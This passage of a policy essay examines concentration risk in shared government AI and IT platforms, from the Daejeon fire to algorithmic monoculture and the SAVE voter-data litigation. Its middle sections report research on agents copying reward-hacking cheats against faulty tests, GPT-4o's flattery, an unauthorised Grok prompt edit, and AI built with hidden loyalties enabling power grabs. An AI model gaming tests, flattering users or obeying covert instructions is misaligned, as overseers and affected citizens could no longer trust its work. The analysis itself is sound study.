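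That figure probably exaggerates the danger outside Daejeon. When the government surveyed all 1,459 public facilities in early 2026, it found only 56 that had not separated lithium batteries as the new standard requires. Fires in 56 buildings are also very unlikely to start on the same night. At Daejeon, one fire destroyed 96 systems and stopped 613 others that would have kept running if they had been elsewhere. As in the calculation for twenty agencies, much of the harm came from services being down together.

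Centralisation also helps to explain why the backups were missing. In March 2024 an agency with systems at Daejeon asked NIRS for disaster recovery for a top-grade system. NIRS refused the following month, saying it first had to settle its policy for such systems. That year the government had forbidden new spending on disaster recovery for the top two grades until it had chosen the best model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Measures That Missed the Mark*. An interior ministry official said this seemed better than paying for the wrong model. The order was a sensible enough way to avoid waste, but it made every agency under it wait at the same time, including those that were ready to act.

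NIRS turned away fire inspectors in May 2024, saying its computer rooms were a secure area, and that one refusal left hundreds of systems uninspected. The instruction to keep files only on G-Drive also removed copies that would otherwise have been spread across thousands of office computers. Those copies would have been untidy and less secure, but they would have survived the fire in Daejeon.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a public company, ran its own systems and so could make a different choice. It built its own recovery centre after an earthquake in 2016 and later disasters, and aims to restore service within four hours. It practises by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. A company that runs nuclear power stations has more reason than most to prepare for disasters, so this example doesn't show that separate agencies would generally do better. British departments mostly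 ran separate systems and still neglected basic controls.

Backups also cost money, and advocates of pooling need to include that in their estimates. For 2026, the Korean plan set aside 212 billion won to run 13 systems at two sites at once, or about 16 billion won per system. Copying the data of another 121 systems would cost about 0.8 billion won per system. If a government pools its systems without a second site, part of the saving is the money that site would have cost. 한 reported in October 2026, a year after the fire, that work on the 13 systems was due to begin that month and finish by mid-2027. The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

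The disaster reached this scale only because backups were missing and the building was shared. Good backups would have kept the outage short, and using separate buildings would have made it much smaller.

### A stolen key and a faulty update

When an official signs in to a cloud email service, the identity service checks the password and issues a token, a short digital pass that names the user and is signed with a secret key. The mail service then accepts any token with a valid signature, without requiring the password again. Anyone who steals the key can therefore create a token in any user's name. A second data centre would not have prevented this kind of intrusion, which several US agencies suffered in 2023.

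A hacking group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of these keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it should have been useless for government mail, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work there. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. At that point Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

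No mailbox stopped working, so asking what would happen if the key disappeared would not have revealed this weakness. To assess the risk of compromise, officials need to ask what someone who controlled the component could read or alter. They also need a way to detect intruders. State Department staff spotted them because their department had paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Agencies with cheaper licences did not have those logs.

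Shared government systems have had similar trouble since. In October 2025 South Korea's intelligence service disclosed that hackers had used officials' stolen digital certificates to access Onnara from September 2022 to July 2025. Onnara is supposed to hold the final versions of the documents lost from G-Drive. In the United States, WIRED reported in September 2025 on a breach of the Homeland Security Information Network, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to share information with police forces and other partners. For about two months in 2023, a wrong access setting had opened a restricted intelligence section to everyone on the network, including people from private companies and foreign users.

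A faulty update can also disable a main system and its standby if both install it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day. CrowdStrike's customers had their own buildings, networks and IT departments, but they shared a supplier that could change all their computers at once.

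### What an AI platform adds

An AI platform depends on buildings, signing keys and updates like any other system, so it can fail through any of them. The new difficulty is the last part of the removal test, whether staff could still do the work by hand.

When a platform fails, too few staff may remain to do its work. Suppose an office has 100 clerks who each decide 20 cases a day. An agent takes over, and ten clerks stay to handle exceptions. If the platform fails, those ten can decide 200 of the day's 2,000 cases. After five working days they are 9,000 cases behind, which is 45 days' work for them. The agent might clear the backlog quickly once it is running again, so a short outage would only be annoying for many services. An outage as long as Korea's would be serious for almost any service.

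The ten clerks may also be out of practice. Evidence from government offices is scarce, but there is some from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall. A clerk who has spent three years approving an agent's decisions could well lose more skill than these doctors, who were still doing the examinations themselves and had used the AI for only a few months.

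Staff may no longer be able to do other work by hand. In the earlier example, an agent adds interest to late payments. If another department holds the payment records, the agent has a credential to read them, but the clerk probably does not. During an outage, the clerk would have to ask a colleague in that department, who may have left. The instructions for unusual cases may exist only as text written for the model and stored on the platform that is down. Some tasks will also be half finished. A paper file shows where the last person stopped, but if the platform holds the only log, staff cannot tell which suppliers have already received interest and may pay some of them twice.

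Agents will also do tasks that no office ever did by hand, such as checking every invoice against every earlier one. An office that loses such a task for a week is no worse off than it was before it had the agent, unless managers have since dropped the older checks.

Some parts of an AI platform are easier to replace than a burnt data centre. Korean health officials built a substitute from commercial web forms in a day, and an office that has lost its usual chatbot can often use another. Work on USAi can continue through an outage at one model company, or an order withdrawing its model, if someone has checked that the agents run properly on another company's model. The sign-in service, connectors and permissions are much harder to replace. An agent on a substitute platform can't read case files until the agency has connected and authorised it.

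The result of a removal test also goes out of date. In a platform's first year, an agency may pass easily because most of the people who used to do the work are still there and the old forms are still available. Three years later it may fail, even if the technology hasn't changed, because the clerks have retired and new staff have never decided a case without the platform. Regular fallback drills would reveal this, provided that they involve the staff who would have to do the work.

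## One model in every agency

Fallback drills prepare an office for an outage, but not for a platform that keeps running and makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a model misreads the rules on self-employment and counts a claimant's business expenses as income. If only one benefits office uses the model, its figures will eventually conflict with another office's, and somebody will ask why. If the benefits, housing and student loan offices all use it, their figures will match and seem to confirm each other.

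These mistakes are a correlated failure because they share a cause, but they would not appear in a log of outages. Researchers call the underlying condition algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field of the same crop.

### How a better tool can lower the total

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even under ordinary conditions, whereas the comparison with farming suggests that it does harm only when something unusual happens. In the paper's basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared tool, which is more accurate but gives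 the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two departments each need an engineer, and the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever department hires them. Each department has an interview panel that ranks the three correctly 40% of the time, swaps the best two 30% of the time and swaps the worst two the other 30%. The shared tool ranks them correctly 50% of the time and makes each swap 25% of the time.

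If both departments use the tool, they hire the top two names on the same list. Whenever the tool swaps the bottom two candidates, which happens 25% of the time, the worst candidate gets a job and the total falls from 15 points to 10. The average total is 15 − 0.25 × 5 = 13.75 points.

If both departments use their panels, the worst candidate gets a job only when the first department hires the best one (70%) and the second department's panel ranks the other two in the wrong order (30%). That happens 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, so the average total is 15 − 0.21 × 5 = 13.95. The panels are less accurate, but the second department gets a separate judgment of the remaining candidates.

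Even so, neither department has a reason to go back to its panel. The table gives the average value of the person a department hires.

| | Other department uses the tool | Other department uses its panel |
|---|---|---|
| Department uses the tool | 6.88 | 7.19 |
| Department uses its panel | 6.81 | 6.98 |

Each department does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with 6.88 when they could have had 6.98. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower. They prove that this kind of loss can happen whenever two conditions hold. When two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm chooses less accurately.

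The effect is usually small. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm averages 0.551 with the tool and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. The effect disappears if the tool is accurate enough, which in the example above means swapping the bottom two candidates less than 21% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

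A government can also avoid the trap more easily than competing firms can. It could tell one department to keep its panel, which would raise the total to 14.0, the best of the three arrangements. The model only covers decisions in which agencies compete for the same people, such as staff or contractors. A benefits office doesn't lose a claimant because the housing office approved her first. In most agency decisions, the bigger risk is that every agency gives the same person the same wrong answer.

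### Refused by every office

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this problem outcome homogenisation, the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent.

Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an eligible person who applies to all three has a one in a thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of being refused by all of them. If the agencies share a model that makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance is one in ten, which is 100 times as high. Each agency's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an inspector who audited the agencies one at a time would see no difference.

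Appeals should help most of these people if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the original ones. Suppose a reviewer misses one wrong refusal in five. If the agencies' mistakes are also independent of each other, the chance that an agency wrongly refuses someone and then rejects the appeal is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the chance that all three do so is 8 in a million. If the same model decides the claims and the appeals, and repeats its mistake every time, the chance is 100,000 in a million. Real cases would fall between these figures, because an appeal usually adds documents or arguments that can change the model's output. Someone who has lost three claims and three appeals may well conclude that she was never entitled to anything, and an official who looks at her file may conclude the same.

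Sharing components doesn't always make systems more likely to fail the same people. In experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often, but the results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. With photographs, systems built on such a model failed less uniformly than systems trained from scratch. The overlap in failures was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of it.

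*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from real decisions. It uses records of 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each post recommended them or didn't. Of the people who applied for ten posts, 4% were recommended for none. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if they had done so independently, only about one person in 6,000 would have been turned down for all ten.

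When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person would have got at least one recommendation somewhere, which suggests that those people were not simply weak applicants. The researchers also reanalysed an older study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. Rejections there very closely matched the pattern expected if each firm had decided independently. US agencies buy from the same kind of market. In May 2023, eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, another hiring vendor.

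In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that exclusion is a weak objection to monoculture in hiring. If ninety firms have one job each, ninety people get jobs whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Monoculture may change who is left out, but not how many. They accept that this argument fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because then a person assessed by several different algorithms has more chances to pass. They find that assumption implausible for hiring, since it would mean that using more algorithms creates more jobs.

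It is a fair description of benefits, though. A pension office pays everyone who qualifies, so if it wrongly refuses one person, nobody else gets that person's money. The reply holds for jobs and perhaps for grants with a fixed budget, but not for entitlements.

### Whether a second vendor would help

Buying models from several companies, as USAi does, reduces concentration risk only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by comparing 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions, and the scores 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job.

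When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An agency that buys the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects.

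These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same case. Suppose an office runs 1,000 cases through two models and each gets 100 wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 10 cases and would give the same wrong answer on about 3. If instead both were wrong on 50 cases and matched on 60% of those, comparing their answers would miss 30 wrong decisions. That is ten times as many, but the comparison would still catch 70 of the first model's 100 mistakes.

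Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all twenty used one model, they would interview the same people and exclude 75% of applicants entirely. When each employer picked a model at random, the excluded share fell to about 20%, even though the models were far from independent. Fully independent rankings would have cut it to 0.3%, but employers would not want that, because some applicants really are unsuitable.

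Models from different companies also make similar mistakes in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and calls the three "a single oracle with noise". That description probably overstates their similarity, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

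Models from different companies do not reliably make different mistakes. Among the pairs of different models compared in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had the most similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different families did not consistently make different errors when judging other models' answers. In one test, removing a single group of judges that tended to agree would have corrected 150 of the 319 wrong majority verdicts.

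The benefit of combining models also depends on the type of task. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, every model fails on some of the same open-ended questions in mathematics and coding, so a vote among them cannot produce the right answer. This almost never happens on multiple-choice questions, where a good way of choosing between models could improve accuracy a lot. Most official decisions are closer to open-ended questions, on which even the best single model can be unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on ten areas of law, including administrative and tax law. The best model answered about 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers.

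An agency would learn more by running two models on a few hundred of its own old cases with known right answers than by counting its vendors.

Using several vendors helps more against faults that one company introduces. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives the example of GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable after OpenAI changed its training to take account of users' votes. An official who asked that model whether a draft policy was sound might have got a flattering answer. A model from a company that hadn't made the same change could have given a more useful one.

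### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also come to share a fault by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how this happens. Each agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that returned the answer the test expected.

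When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's latest program and labelled it accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check assigned the label based only on whether the program passed the tests.

One agent's workaround could easily spread to other departments on the same platform. Suppose that an agent can't find a claimant's date of birth and enters 1 January 1900, because the software won't close a file without a date. Other agents on the platform then read the file as an example of how to close difficult cases, and within a week several departments have recorded the same false date for hundreds of claimants.

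Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer checked the programs, it approved only 1 cheat in 172, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the file cheated too. When the file added that auditors had later overturned the decision to accept the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated if the file marked it as accepted.

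Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over the next rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem.

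It is unclear how far these results apply to government work. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate fault. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a government can't prevent cheating just by choosing a brand. It can also limit what agents see of one another's work and require more than the absence of a software error before work is marked "accepted".

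### One instruction for every agency

Every agency's agents may also change their behaviour at once because someone has changed their instructions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator places before whatever the user types. It can set the tone of a chatbot's answers, and can also specify which claims an agent should treat as suspicious. If several agencies share one prompt, anyone who can edit it can change how all of them work without contacting any of them.

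This happened to a public chatbot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt of the version of xAI's Grok that answers questions on the social network X. The new text told it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

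xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". It said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and promised checks to stop employees from doing this again, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI didn't say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorised change too, The Decoder (2025) noted, and it has since published Grok's prompts.

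Nobody outside xAI has confirmed this account, and the incident did not involve a government platform, but America.gov now runs partly on Grok. People noticed the change because the replies were absurd. They would have been less likely to notice a line telling an agent to refuse any claim with a missing document instead of asking for the document, because it would have produced thousands of ordinary-looking letters.

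An unauthorised edit is at least something that the people in charge want to stop. The harder case is an improper instruction that comes from them. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. The part of their argument that matters most here has five steps:

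1. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs many other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians.
2. Those people can refuse, stall or tell the press. The need for their help therefore restrains leaders even where the law fails to.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do those people's work.
4. Somebody could build these systems to obey one person or a small group, either openly or through a hidden loyalty.
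5. A few people at the top of a government or an AI company could control such systems.

If all five are true, a small group no longer has to persuade many others. The same reasoning applies to abuses well short of a coup. Suppose a minister wants twenty agencies to find reasons to refuse permits and payments to the government's critics. If one official in each agency must carry out the order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and making it public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one person can put the order into a prompt shared by all twenty agencies, the chance is 10%.

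The calculation overstates the protection officials provide, since people who fear for their jobs tend to give way together. Refusal doesn't always stop an order, either. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. But the two departures made the order a national scandal within hours, and when an order is carried out by editing a prompt, nobody has the chance to alert the public by resigning.

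The claim that AI could do officials' work is the least well supported for now. Judging by the announcements, the first four Emirati agents mostly assist staff, who can still object. But that check gradually weakens as offices cut staff. An office that goes from 100 clerks to ten loses 90 people who might have noticed something odd, and the ten who remain mostly see the exceptions the agent passes to them.

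It is less certain whether AI systems would obey. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than any official, because it would refuse in every agency at once and ministers could not threaten it with personal consequences. But the person who writes the prompt can try fifty wordings in private until one works, whereas a minister who made fifty improper requests to civil servants would soon be exposed in the press. An unlawful order can also look harmless. For example, an instruction to send files with certain features for extra checks seems routine to anyone who doesn't know that the features identify the government's critics.

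Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers can protect against misuse even if their models make many of the same mistakes, about tax law for example, because the models can still have different owners, different prompts and different people who would have to agree to an improper change. That protection disappears if a shared platform sends one government-written prompt to all the models.

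### The case for a single model

Uniform treatment is a public good. Two people with the same income and the same rent should get the same housing support, whichever official handles their claim. The discretion that lets officials refuse an unlawful order also lets them favour a cousin or turn away people with foreign names. The twenty officials who together have an 88% chance of exposing an abuse would have the same chance of obstructing a lawful reform if each disliked it enough to be as likely to act.

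A single model is also easier to check. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm determines the outcomes, investigators can trace discrimination to it directly, whereas with many algorithms the result depends on how they interact. Records from pymetrics, which cover hundreds of models, support this point. An earlier analysis by the company's researchers pooled all applications and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested each post separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of them, which the pooled results had hidden.

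Because the same study examined an algorithm, the researchers could calculate how every applicant would have fared at every post, which nobody could do with a thousand human interviewers. Correcting a fault can also be quick. xAI undid its prompt change within hours, while retraining several thousand caseworkers would take months.

These are good reasons to prefer software that investigators can test over officials whose reasoning nobody records, but weaker reasons to prefer one model to two. An audit finds the faults that auditors think to look for, while a disagreement between two systems can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. If there is only one system, the auditors have to get a second opinion another way, for example by asking experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's answers.

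An audit of the model also provides little information about how it will behave under next week's prompt. Even a contract that lets the government test or suspend a vendor's model does not protect against an instruction that the government wrote. To check the effect of such an instruction, a reviewer independent of the prompt's author would need the exact instructions and model version used for each decision. The reviewer could then rerun a refused claim under the previous month's instructions and see whether the answer changes.

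Uniform rules do not require uniform software either. The law on a self-employed claimant's expenses is the same in every office, so two separately built systems that apply it correctly will agree. If they disagree on a claim, at least one has applied the law incorrectly, and the office knows to check that claim's file.

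## Scope creep between agencies

Scope creep is the use of data or a system for purposes it was not authorised for. Even an AI model that applies the law correctly can harm people if one agency uses it on records that those people gave to another agency for a different reason.

Scope creep differs from both lawful reuse and a breach. Suppose a statute requires a tax office to send graduates' incomes to the student loan office, which uses them to set repayments. This is lawful reuse because the legislature approved the new purpose first. If a criminal steals the file, that is a breach. If the loan office searches the file, without legal authority, for people the immigration service wants to find, that is scope creep. The loan office's staff have valid passwords and open the file every day, so nothing about their access would trigger a security alert.

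Real cases are hard to classify as lawful or unlawful because officials rarely admit to exceeding their authority. They usually cite a broad statute, and courts can take years to decide whether it covers the new use of data. In the largest recent American case, judges still disagree about whether the government's new use of Social Security records is lawful.

### What the law lets agencies share

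Purpose limitation is the principle that an organisation may use personal data only for the purposes it specified when it collected them, or for compatible ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies it to companies and most public bodies. To judge compatibility, an agency has to consider, among other things, how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one and how the new use could affect the people concerned. National parliaments can still authorise an incompatible use for certain public aims, but they have to pass a law in public to do so.

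Germany's Constitutional Court had already gone further in a 1983 case about the national census. The census law would have let local authorities use people's answers to correct the register of residents, and would have passed some answers to other authorities. The Court upheld the census itself but struck down those provisions. It reasoned that people who can't tell what the state knows about them may stop exercising their rights, and that no piece of data is trivial once computers can combine it with others. German lawyers call this informational separation of powers, meaning that each office may hold the data its own task requires, but the state as a whole may not have access to everything its offices hold.

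In 2023 the same Court found laws in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because of how they let police use software to search many databases at once, even though the police already held the data lawfully. Police in Hesse used a Palantir product for these searches. Joining records can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis is a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. The more kinds of data and methods a law allows, the more serious the danger must be before police may use them.

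A similar fear led to the U.S. Privacy Act of 1974. In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would bring agencies' records together, probably under people's Social Security numbers, and the public outcry prompted hearings in Congress. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan traces this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a record about a person to anyone else, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies.

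One exception, "need to know", lets employees of the agency that holds a record see it if they need it for their duties. This is sensible for a pensions clerk, but it also lets an outsider who becomes an employee get access without any disclosure between agencies.

The "routine use" exception lets an agency share a record with others if the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The agency must describe the use in a published notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment before a new use begins.

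Computer matching has had additional rules since 1988. For example, two agencies need a written agreement before they compare their databases to check who qualifies for a benefit. They also have to verify a match independently and notify the person before they cut a payment. Congress added that nothing in the 1988 law authorises a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' systems. Agencies therefore can't rely on that law to do either, but they can still look for authority elsewhere.

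### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos", which he blamed for waste and fraud. Agency heads were to give officials he designated full access to all unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed, and to rewrite any rules that prevented this. He also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order did not amend the Privacy Act, which a president can't do alone, but inside agencies it shifted the burden of justification from officials who wanted to share records to those who wanted to keep them separate.

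The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump had set up in January, was already seeking access to Social Security records. A trial court restricted that access in April 2025, and the Supreme Court suspended the restriction in June. A divided appeals court threw out the restriction in April 2026, according to Law360's *En Banc 4th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Suit Over DOGE Access* (2026).

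That suit was about whether DOGE's staff could see the records. The evidence about what they did with them is weaker. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied the agency's master file, with details of more than 300 million people, to a cloud system without independent security checks. The agency replied that it knew of no compromise. This remains one person's allegation, though he was well placed to know.

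In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the trial court, acknowledging that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement to help a political group analyse voter lists. The department said the agency had seen no evidence that Social Security data reached the group.

### From benefit checks to voter rolls

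The best-documented American case is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress ordered it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for certain benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched DHS's own immigration records, according to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. An official entered one person's immigration number and received that person's status. States began using SAVE to check voters in 2005, but it generally couldn't confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

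Five days after the order on silos, Trump signed another directing DHS to help states check the citizenship of registered voters. On 15 May 2025 DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement to link their systems, and a week later they launched the new SAVE. A state can now upload a spreadsheet of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends these to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each item matches its records and what those records show about citizenship.

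If those records don't confirm that someone is a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case that remains unclear. Sauer (2026) stresses in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's request to the Supreme Court, that SAVE never reports that a person is not a citizen. If SAVE can't confirm citizenship, the state asks the voter for proof.

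SAVE handled about 25 million queries in the 2024 fiscal year and 200 million in 2025. Over 1,300 federal, state and local agencies use it, and 27 states use it to check voters.

The weak point is the Social Security data. The Social Security Administration records people's citizenship when they apply for a number, but people who later become citizens don't have to tell it. Its records are accurate enough for its own work but out of date for some naturalised voters. The agency had warned of this, and internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 noted that the gaps could produce false results. Purpose limitation, usually a privacy rule, would also have protected accuracy here.

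Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa, became a US citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, which flagged more than 2,700 people as potential noncitizens, including Nel. He did not answer the county's letter in time, and officials removed him from the rolls. He later showed them his passport, regained his registration and voted in the spring of 2026, as Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*.

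It is much harder to say how common such mistakes are. A government spokesperson quoted by Joffe-Block said that by April 2026 states had run more than 60 million voters through the new system, which marked 21,000 as potential noncitizens. About one voter in 2,900 was therefore flagged, but this is not an error rate. If half of the 21,000 were citizens, a defender of SAVE could correctly say that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.02% of the voters it checked, and a critic could correctly say that half its flags were wrong. Measuring the error rate would require investigating a random sample of the flagged voters, and a sample of the others to find the noncitizens SAVE had missed.

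### The courts divide

The League of Women Voters and a privacy organisation sued. In June 2026 Judge Sooknanan ruled for them and set the new system aside. She found that it broke the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule and the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure. The agencies had also run the system for five months before DHS published a notice, and that notice put the changes into effect before anyone could comment.

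Much depends on how a judge reads the word "compatible", and Sooknanan and Judge Gregory Katsas, who later dissented in the appeals court, read it differently. Sooknanan looked for real overlap between the two purposes and found none, because the Social Security Administration had collected the data to administer benefits and work authorisation, not to check voters. Katsas, in an opinion that Sauer attached to the application, thought she had described the purpose too narrowly. In his view, the agency collects the data to establish whether people may work or receive benefits, and checking whether they may vote serves the same general purpose.

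On his reading, the exception has few limits. Nearly every government record helps establish whether somebody is entitled to something, so at that level of generality nearly every reuse would be compatible. But on Sooknanan's reading, agencies would need new legislation for many reuses that people would welcome.

The appeals court voted two to one not to let the new SAVE run during the appeal. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), by a vote of 6–3 according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration statute that forbids officials to restrict the sharing of citizenship or immigration information with DHS, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority reasoned that officials could hardly obey both that statute and the Privacy Act,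 so the newer statute probably overrides the older limits.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that the 1996 statute restrains officials and agencies but does not repeal the laws they apply. The majority called this distinction illusory, because an official who cites a law to refuse a request is still refusing it. The D.C. Circuit had made a different objection, about a narrower clause that requires DHS to answer agencies' questions about citizenship. The court noted that in the same 1996 legislation, Congress expressly let the Social Security Administration match names and numbers to verify workers and specified what it could reply, so Congress knew how to authorise such a link when it wanted one.

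In *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*, Stella (2026) reports that the three dissenters also said the majority had ignored real harms to voters. The majority itself accepted that one member of the League, a naturalised citizen in Louisiana, has an outdated Social Security record. The legality of the system is still unsettled, because the Supreme Court found only that the challengers will probably lose, and the appeal continues. The Court's reasoning also depends on a statute about citizenship and immigration, so it would not by itself give access to tax or medical records.

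The litigation also shows how scope creep can add to concentration risk. The dispute was about voter rolls, but when Sooknanan set the new SAVE aside, the ruling covered its searches by Social Security number and its bulk checks for every purpose. This slowed checks for some housing benefits and commercial driving licences, though the older version of SAVE still worked. A court in Florida then ordered DHS to restore the searches and bulk checks for four states that had a settlement with it.

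The government has found further uses for such data. In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to use SAVE and other federal records to compile lists of citizens eligible to vote in each state. The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. California* reasoned that the states could not yet challenge this order, because it binds only the president's own subordinate and any harm would come from later steps. That may be sound law on who can sue, but it means states must wait until the lists do them concrete harm.

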